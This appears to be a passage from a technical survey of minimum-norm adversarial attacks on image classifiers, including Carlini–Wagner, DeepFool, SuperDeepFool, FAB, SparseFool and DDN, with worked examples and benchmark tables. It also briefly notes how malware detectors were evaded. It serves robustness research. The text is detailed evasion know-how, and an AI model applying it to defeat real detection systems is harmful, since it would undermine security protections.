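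Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the search was failing. Their output was so flat around most malicious files that the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues kept the descent going by adding a term that pulls the file towards known harmless ones.

### Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but changed the loss, the way of keeping pixels in range and the optimiser. They minimise

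‖r‖₂² + c·g(x + r), where g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ k of f_i(x′) − f_k(x′), −κ ).

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, g is the amount by which class k's logit falls below that maximum, and it is zero once class k's logit reaches it. This makes g the many-class version of max(0, 1 − t), so extra confidence in class k doesn't reduce it further. With a positive κ, the attack continues until class k's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ.

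They chose this loss after comparing seven on 1,000 MNIST instances. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average distortion was 25% larger with cross-entropy. The same margin computed from softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner found that the target logit rises almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial example, so the target's probability follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at the start. This makes a loss based on probabilities hard to balance against the distance. In the one-dimensional example with the S-shaped loss, a descent from t = 0 stays near 0 until the weight on the distance falls below about 0.006. By then, that weight is too small to limit the distance well, and the descent continues to about t = 1.6. Equivalently, the weight on the loss, c, must be huge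 to start the search, and is then far too large near the boundary. For one such loss, they measured an average c of a million. They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because cross-entropy falls by nearly 1 for each unit increase in the logit of class k, even when k has almost no probability.

To keep the pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid pixel. This lets them use optimisers that can't handle constraints, and they chose Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable. The substitution made less difference than the choice of loss did. In the test with random targets, clipping the pixels after each step gave slightly smaller distortions than the substitution.

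Because c now multiplies the loss, the smallest successful value is usually best, and the attack finds it by binary search. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer, because gradient descent takes its first steps wherever the loss falls fastest and may end at a more distant part of the boundary. A perfect minimiser would stop at the boundary for any large c, as in the one-dimensional example. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best over all values of c, and in 98% the distance was within 30% of the best.

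The attack also restarts from random points near the image, in case the first descent ends in a poor local minimum. Finally, it rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels. If rounding undoes the misclassification, a greedy search changes one pixel at a time until the image is misclassified again.

To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the weight c for each image and ran 10,000 descent steps for each value. Later augmented Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during the descent. They describe their attack as 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks such as DeepFool, but it found smaller perturbations. For the nearest wrong class, the average ℓ2 distances were 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. This second comparison omits the L-BFGS attack, which they describe as weaker than DeepFool. The ℓ2 distances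 reported for L-BFGS in 2013 cannot be used instead because they were measured on different networks.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack works by elimination. It runs the ℓ2 attack, then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of g at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It repeats these steps until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last set of pixels that succeeded. This set is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. On MNIST with random targets, the attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of an earlier attack that adds pixels greedily.

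The ℓ∞ norm has a gradient only for the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, gradient descent shrinks the larger change while the other grows, and then the reverse happens. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and is reduced by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it, until the attack can no longer keep them there.

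Carlini and Wagner say that their attacks give smaller distortions than earlier ones in every case, but their results contain an exception. On CIFAR-10, with the nearest wrong class as the target, an earlier attack that takes repeated small steps along the signs of the gradient reached an ℓ∞ distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for theirs.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives the exact drops as 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

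The defence trains two networks with the same architecture. The first learns from the ordinary labels, but its softmax divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, which makes its probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, then classifies new images with T set to 1.

During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger than usual to make up for the division by T. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the division is removed after training, logits this large make softmax produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1. A class whose logit is 5 below the largest has a probability of roughly 0.7%, but a class 500 below has about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The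 gradient of the probability also rounds to zero, so the L-BFGS attack has no direction to move in and stops.

Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it doesn't move the decision boundary. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack while nearby misclassified inputs remain. To make the L-BFGS attack work, it is enough either to divide the logits by T again before the softmax or to replace cross-entropy with the logit margin.

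Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. The average distances with random targets were as follows.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0 | 16 pixels | 19 pixels |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

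Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is a little too harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the ℓ2 distance to 0.60, although this is still a root-mean-square change of less than 3 brightness levels.

Tests on MNIST at different temperatures show that an attack's success rate can be a misleading measure of robustness. In the original tests, the success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner measured the average distance to an adversarial example over the same range and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and distance, so raising the temperature had no visible effect on the distance.

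They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by transferring examples from an ordinary network. To do this they raised κ, which pushes the perturbed image deeper into the wrong class but makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Between two ordinary MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. Reaching that rate against a distilled network required κ = 40.

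## DeepFool and attacks that project onto the boundary

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack can take thousands of gradient steps per image. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published a year earlier, typically takes fewer than three. At each step, it approximates the classifier with a linear one, calculates where the decision boundary would be under that approximation, and moves the image there. It doesn't require choosing a loss or searching for a weight.

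### Flat boundaries

Suppose there are two classes, and let f be the logit of the class assigned to the original image x minus the logit of the other class. The classification changes when f drops below zero. If f(x) = w·x + b, with a fixed gradient w and a constant b, adding a perturbation r to the image changes f by the dot product w·r. The perturbed image therefore reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x).

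By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·r is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so r must be at least f(x)/‖w‖₂ long. The perturbation

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

has exactly this length and satisfies the equation, so it is the shortest one. It runs directly against the gradient, which makes it the perpendicular from x to the boundary plane. For the toy classifier in the first section, with a lead of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3, the formula gives the distance of 0.2 found there.

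### Curved boundaries

For a deep network, DeepFool applies the same formula to the tangent of f at the current point x_i:

r_i = −f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖₂², then x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.

It recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats this until the answer changes.

DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, which solves f(t) = 0 for one variable by moving from t to t − f(t)/f′(t). An image has n variables but there is only one equation, so the solutions of the linearised equation form a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the closest point on it.

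For example, if f(x, y) = x² + y and the starting point is (1, 0), the gradient there is (2, 1), with squared length 5. The first step is therefore (−0.4, −0.2), ignoring the pixel range as DeepFool's formula does.

| Step | Point | Remaining lead | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.600, −0.200) | 0.16 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (0.521, −0.266) | 0.006 | 0.547 |
| 3 | (0.518, −0.269) | 0.00001 | 0.552 |

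The lead shrinks very quickly but never becomes negative, so the classifier's answer never changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary. In the example, this gives (0.509, −0.274), where the lead is −0.015. The 2% has become a convention, and *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses the same value when it applies DeepFool to push data points towards a boundary.

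### Several classes and other norms

With more than two classes, each class k has its own boundary with the current class c. Let g_k be the gap f_c(x) − f_k(x) between their logits, and w_k the difference ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x) between their gradients. The linearised boundary with class k is g_k/‖w_k‖₂ away from x. DeepFool calculates this distance for every other class, picks the smallest, and takes the step (g_k/‖w_k‖₂²) w_k. If the logits are linear, the length of this step is the exact minimum distance to the boundary. Otherwise DeepFool repeats the comparison after each step, and the nearest class can change between steps.

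For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. It bounds |w·r| by ‖w‖_q‖r‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1, and ℓq is then called the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓp distance to the boundary with class k becomes g_k/‖w_k‖_q. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. An ℓ∞ step therefore changes every input value by the same amount, g_k/‖w_k‖₁, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of w_k. An ℓ1 step changes only the input value whose entry in w_k is largest in absolute value.

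The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. Consider three classes with logits

f₁ = 3x + y, f₂ = x + 2y + 1 and f₃ = −x + 4y + 0.4

at the point (2, 1). The logits there are 7, 5 and 2.4, so the answer is class 1.

| | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to class 1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Gradient difference w_k | (−2, 1) | (−4, 3) |
| ℓ1 distance | 2/2 = 1 | 4.6/4 = 1.15 |
| ℓ2 distance | 2/√5 = 0.894 | 4.6/5 = 0.92 |
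| ℓ∞ distance | 2/3 = 0.667 | 4.6/7 = 0.657 |

In ℓ2, class 2 is nearest and the step is (−0.8, 0.4). It leads to (1.2, 1.4), where classes 1 and 2 tie at 5 and class 3 scores 4.8. In ℓ∞, class 3 is nearest, even though its gap is more than twice that of class 2. The step (−0.657, 0.657) leads to a tie between classes 1 and 3 at about 5.69, just above class 2 at 5.66.

### Comparison with L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

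Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the L-BFGS attack and with the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which takes a single step,

r = ε · sign(∇ loss(x, y)),

where the loss is the one used in training and y is the true class. Every pixel value changes by ε. For two classes with linear logits, this is the same direction as DeepFool's ℓ∞ step, and the two attacks differ only in how they set the step's length.

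The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image, and the time per image. The times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from a 2015 laptop and those for ImageNet from a graphics card.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
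| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those of L-BFGS, and it ran more than 30 times faster. These were the first such measurements for leading ImageNet networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool these networks. The table's figure for GoogLeNet, 0.0019, is closer to 1/500, which is still far too small to notice.

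The fast gradient sign method needed perturbations 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's, but this comparison is unfair to it in two ways. Changing every pixel equally suits ℓ∞, whereas the table measures ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the ratio on the four smaller networks was only 1.9 to 3. The method also used one ε for all of a network's images, the smallest that made it misclassify 90% of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed. (On some datasets no ε, however large, reached 100%, because a single fixed direction can miss every wrong answer.)

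Cinà and colleagues later searched for the smallest successful ε for each image separately. They tested attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, and scored them on a scale where 100 means matching the best tested attack on every image. In ℓ∞, the order reversed, with the fast gradient sign method scoring 62.9 and DeepFool 46.8. In ℓ2, the fast gradient sign method scored 37.9, and two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3. All of these were among the five lowest scores in their norm, while the leading attacks scored 97.6 in ℓ∞ and 92.9 in ℓ2. DeepFool is still used to measure robustness, however. *QShield* (2026), a paper on a defence based on quantum circuits, calls it a valuable tool for measuring a classifier's minimum vulnerability.

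### Fine-tuning on perturbed images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to make networks more robust. They trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the training set, with every image perturbed. The average distance to the boundary rose by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on the Network in Network model. Because they used DeepFool for both the training and the measurement, part of the gain could be specific to that attack.

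Training instead on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method sometimes reduced the distance, and it raised the test error on unperturbed images in all four cases.

| Network | No perturbation | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

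They suspected that the second set of perturbations was too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the resulting networks were less robust than those trained on the original perturbations. Their explanation is that a large enough perturbation can change the true class. In one of their examples, a handwritten 1 looks more and more like a 7 as the perturbation grows. Training on such an image under its old label teaches the network a mistake.

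Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite effect on accuracy. Their method lowered the MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, but they trained with a modified loss, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued ordinary training on perturbed images alone.

### Why the end point need not be the nearest

Each DeepFool step takes the shortest path from the current point to the linearised boundary. After the first step, the formula no longer uses the original image, so the total perturbation can be larger than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and say it may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

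In the example with f(x, y) = x² + y, DeepFool ends 0.552 from the starting point, but the nearest boundary point, (0.590, −0.348), is 0.538 from the start. DeepFool's first step follows the gradient at (1, 0), which points in a somewhat different direction from the gradient at the boundary.

A smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested whether DeepFool's do too. To test the first property, they shortened DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images step by step. Even a slight shortening would make a perturbation that ended on the boundary fail, but the success rate did not drop sharply until they had removed about 10% of the length. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which can lie well beyond the boundary.

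For the second property, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point. A perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle has a cosine of 1. The average was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, which are larger. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82°, so the perturbations on ResNet-18 ran almost parallel to the local boundary.

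A perturbation can have both properties and still not be the smallest. Someone standing in a rectangular room can walk to any of the four walls at a right angle, but usually only one wall is nearest.

### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool adds one operation to DeepFool. It first runs DeepFool from the current point until it reaches a misclassified point x̃. It then computes the gradient difference w between the new class and the original class at x̃, and moves to

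x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) w,

where x₀ is the original image. This is the point nearest to x₀ on the plane through x̃ that is perpendicular to w. If the classifier still gives the original answer there, the method runs DeepFool again from that point and projects again.

In the worked example, the gradient at DeepFool's end point is (1.036, 1), and the projection moves the point to (0.616, −0.370). The lead there is still positive (0.010). One more DeepFool step brings the point back to the boundary at a distance of 0.539 from the start, which reduces the excess over the true minimum from 2.6% to 0.3%.

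Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried different numbers of DeepFool steps and projections per round on a CIFAR-10 network.

| Variant | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool alone | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 step, then 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 step, then 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 steps, then 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| Steps until misclassified, then 1 projection | 0.10 | 32 |

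They speculate that repeated projections undo some of DeepFool's progress, since a projection can only shorten the perturbation while a DeepFool step moves it towards the boundary. They prove that the DeepFool steps converge to a boundary point if the starting point is close enough to the boundary and the gradient neither changes too fast nor gets too close to zero. They also prove that repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to zero, but they have no such proof for the combination of DeepFool steps and projections.

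SuperDeepFool improved on DeepFool by much more on big networks than in the two-variable example. On ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network, SuperDeepFool reached a median distance of 0.09 with 37 gradient computations, while DeepFool reached 0.31 with 23. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.21 with more than 82,000. On a version of the network trained to resist perturbations, the medians were 0.80 for SuperDeepFool, 1.36 for DeepFool and 1.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On an MNIST network with a strong defence, an augmented Lagrangian attack reached a smaller distance than SuperDeepFool, 1.26 compared with 1.37, but used 1,000 gradient computations instead of 52.

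Most of DeepFool's error on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network came from its direction rather than from overshooting. A final search along the line back to the original image removes the overshoot, but it only reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without the search and 0.09 with it. On three robust networks, the search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19% and SuperDeepFool's by 2% to 5%. SuperDeepFool's directions were still imperfect, with an average cosine of 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10.

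SuperDeepFool is fast enough to produce perturbed images during training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on such images and compared it with one that another group had trained using a different minimum-norm attack. The median distance, measured with SuperDeepFool, was 1.01 for their network and 0.73 for the other. Three of four other attacks also showed a clear increase, but the fourth gave 1.43 for both. Under a set of standard attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their network's robust accuracy was 68.1%, only slightly above the other's 67.5%.

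### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

An earlier fix, from Croce and Hein (2020) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keeps the search close to the original image throughout. It starts from the same linearised boundaries as DeepFool but changes almost all of the later steps.

The first change is to account for the pixel range during the projection. Croce and Hein describe DeepFool as projecting onto the plane and then clipping any value outside the range, which can move the image off the plane. Take the toy classifier from the first section, whose lead is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.7, at the image (0.05, 0.35, 0.5). The lead is 0.6, and the unrestricted step ends at (−0.083, 0.217, 0.433). Clipping the first pixel to 0 leaves a lead of 0.167, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (0, 0.15, 0.4), at a distance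 of 0.229. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack computes this point directly, in time proportional to n log n for n pixels, about the time needed to sort them. If the plane doesn't pass through the cube of valid images, the attack moves to the corner of the cube nearest the plane.

The attack then projects both the current point and the original image onto the same plane and takes a weighted average of the two projections. This average lies on the plane and is usually closer to the original image than the current point's projection is. The weight on the original image's projection depends on how far the current point and the original image are from the plane. It is limited to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the plane is an approximation made at the current point and may be poor near the original. The attack also steps past the plane by 5% on these datasets.

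This attack continues after the classifier's answer changes, whereas DeepFool stops there. It moves the misclassified point 10% of the way back towards the original image and starts the next step from there, so it gradually follows the boundary inwards. It finishes with three interpolations along the line to the original image to remove any remaining overshoot. It can also restart from random points around the image, at half the best distance found so far.

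Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack, averaged over several networks and five budgets per network. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a bounded attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and moves the image back within the budget. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

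| Data and norm | DeepFool (SparseFool in ℓ1) | PGD | Fast Adaptive Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 64.5% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 35.6% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 | 45.7% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ1 | 71.3% | 40.6% | 38.1% |

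Some attacks did far worse in individual cases than on average. For one network and ℓ2 budget, robust accuracy was 91 points higher under DeepFool than under the strongest attack. The largest such gap for the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack in ℓ2 was 1.6 points. These figures are for 100 restarts on the smaller datasets, but with ten restarts FAB's average robust accuracy in ℓ2 on those datasets was still 36.4%. Ten restarts took about 20 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and one run covered all five budgets. PGD with 100 restarts took almost nine hours.

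Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack or DeepFool, because both calculate a linearised distance by dividing the gap between two logits by the size of its gradient, and the constant cancels. This protects them against the gradient masking that made defensive distillation look strong. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence on which PGD with a cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 90.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million brought this down to 12.9%, and larger steps brought it to 2.5%. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack reached 0.3% on the original network without adjustment.

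The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because every step compares the boundaries with all of them. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein suggest targeting one likely wrong class per run and accepting any misclassification that results. SuperDeepFool is faster. On the ordinary ImageNet network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation of 0.10 for the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool, but the former used 900 gradient computations and the latter 37.

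The attack is one of four in AutoAttack, the standard collection for measuring robust accuracy. The 2026 pool of seven minimum-norm attacks from Scionis and colleagues does not include it, DeepFool, or SuperDeepFool. However, their own attack uses DeepFool's distance formula to choose its starting radius. The formula gives a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, with the gradient measured in the dual norm.

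### SparseFool

Finding the fewest pixels to change in order to fool a classifier is computationally hard in general, so researchers often minimise the ℓ1 norm instead, which also favours changing few values. DeepFool has an ℓ1 version, but it usually fails once pixel values have to stay in the valid range. *SparseFool*, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, reports that it fooled an ImageNet network, VGG-16, almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 in a 224 × 224 image. After the values were clipped to the valid range, the success rate was 13%. Clipping at every step instead of at the end didn't help. Clipping rarely matters for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations because they change each pixel so little, but a sparse perturbation relies on a few very large changes.

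SparseFool first runs ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to find a point near the boundary, and uses the gradient there to approximate the boundary by a plane. It then changes the pixel value with the steepest slope by the amount needed to reach the plane. If the value hits the end of its range first, the method leaves it there and moves on to the value with the next steepest slope. Once the image reaches the plane, SparseFool checks whether the predicted class has changed. If it hasn't, because the real boundary curves away from the plane, the method computes a new plane and continues.

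For a flat boundary, this gives the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, but not always the one that changes the fewest pixels. At the image (0.05, 0.35, 0.5), the toy classifier's lead is 0.6 and the first two pixels both have a slope of 2. Lowering only the second pixel by 0.3 reaches the boundary. Lowering the first pixel to zero and the second by 0.25 also reaches it. Both perturbations have an ℓ1 size of 0.3, but the second changes an extra pixel.

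The parameter λ sets how far beyond the boundary the plane lies. Values near 1 give sparser perturbations but make the attack slower and more likely to fail. Modas and colleagues used 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10. They compared SparseFool with two earlier attacks, JSMA and the one-pixel attack. JSMA picks pixels greedily by their influence on the logits. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search, and it is so slow that they ran it on only 100 images.

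| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.28 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.73 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

The percentages are the median share of pixels changed. On VGG-19, SparseFool changed about 11 of the 1,024 pixels, whereas the one-pixel attack needed one or two. SparseFool is faster, which lets it handle ImageNet. It fooled all four networks tested there on every image, taking 5 to 10 seconds per image and changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen values to black or full brightness succeeded on at most 18.2% of the images.

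These changes are often visible because a pixel's value may go from one end of its range to the other. Modas and colleagues therefore tried limiting how much each value could change. On 100 ImageNet pictures, a limit of about 25 brightness levels barely increased the number of changed pixels, but tighter limits increased it sharply. In one example, the share of changed pixels rose from 0.23% with no limit to 1.06% with a limit of 30 levels and 4.30% with a limit of 10.

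To fool a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand small ℓ∞ perturbations, SparseFool had to change a median of 2.44% of an image's pixels, or about 25, compared with 13 for the ordinary network.

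## Later attacks that adjust the radius or walk along the boundary

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses most of its computation to search for the weight c, because no single value suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that networks trained to resist attacks often needed larger values. Later attacks avoid this search by replacing the weight with a radius around the original image, following the boundary inwards from a misclassified image, or correcting the weight at every step.

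### Adjusting the radius

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues call their ℓ2 attack Decoupled Direction and Norm. It resembles projected gradient descent, except that the budget changes at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the network already misclassifies the current image, cut the radius by 5%. If not, raise it by 5%.
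3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation until its ℓ2 length equals the new radius, then clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to whole brightness levels.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that produced a wrong answer. The radius starts at 1, and a hundred cuts of 5% reduce it to 0.006, small enough to find a change of one brightness level in a single value. On the toy classifier from the first section, whose true distance is 0.2, the direction is right from the first step and only the radius needs adjusting. Without rounding, the radius falls to 0.203 after 33 steps, and the perturbed input then crosses back and forth over the boundary. Every two steps multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and after 45 steps the best distance is 0.2004.

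Each step of Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) takes one forward and one backward pass. On Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, 100 steps gave a median distance of 0.32 and took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave 0.40, using about 21,300 gradients per image and more than 35 hours. DeepFool's median was lower, at 0.27 with 41 gradients, but it failed on 1.5% of the images. DDN does better than DeepFool on robust networks. On a commonly tested MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on bounded ℓ∞ attacks, DDN's median was 1.90 and DeepFool's was 5.29, though DDN failed on 0.4% of the images.

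The attack is also fast enough to use in training. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues trained an MNIST network on its perturbations and measured a robust accuracy of 87.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 67.3% for the Madry network. The comparison favours their network because the Madry network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Decoupled Direction and Norm works only in ℓ2. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues extend the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They argue that stretching every perturbation to the full radius hinders the search, especially for sparse perturbations, so their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm, only shortens perturbations that exceed the radius. It uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, and its adjustments to the radius get smaller over time. Until its first success, it sets the radius with DeepFool's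 distance formula,

radius = ‖r‖_p + lead / ‖gradient of the lead‖_q,

where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. On the toy classifier this gives 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 at the first step.

On three robust CIFAR-10 networks, Fast Minimum-Norm came within 10% of its final ℓ2 distance after 7 to 28 queries. It performs worse where the gradient carries little information. On one heavily defended MNIST network, it finished at an ℓ2 distance of 0.94, while Decoupled Direction and Norm reached 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images are the cause. Short runs can also fail to find any perturbation that fools the network. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) ran Fast Minimum-Norm for 100 steps on four MNIST networks and fooled them on only 71% of the images on average, compared with 96% after 1,000 steps.

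Scionis and colleagues applied the same radius rule to Auto-PGD (APGD), a bounded attack that sets its own step size. Their version, APGD_min, begins with the linear estimate of the distance. After each success it shrinks the radius towards the best distance found, and after each failure it expands the radius. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

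The direction of each step depends on the norm. As *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes for APGD, the attack follows the signs of the gradient in ℓ∞, the gradient scaled to length 1 in ℓ2, and only the largest gradient entries in ℓ1. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), ordinary APGD clips pixels to the valid range after computing the perturbation, while its ℓ1 version accounts for the range during the search. APGD_min also does this in ℓ1. Scionis and colleagues allow it 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes in total. When they let an algorithm divide 4,000 passes among several attacks, APGD_min received 3,200 in ℓ∞ and 2,900 in ℓ1, but 1,600 in ℓ2.

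### Walking along the boundary with gradients

All the attacks above start at or near the original image, where a defended network's gradients may be useless. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from the other side:

1. Take the nearest image in the dataset that the network classifies differently, and bisect up to ten times between it and the original to find the boundary.
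2. Compute the gradient of the logit margin there, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and approximate the boundary by a plane.
3. Among the valid points on this plane within a set step length, move to the one closest to the original image. Repeat from step 2.

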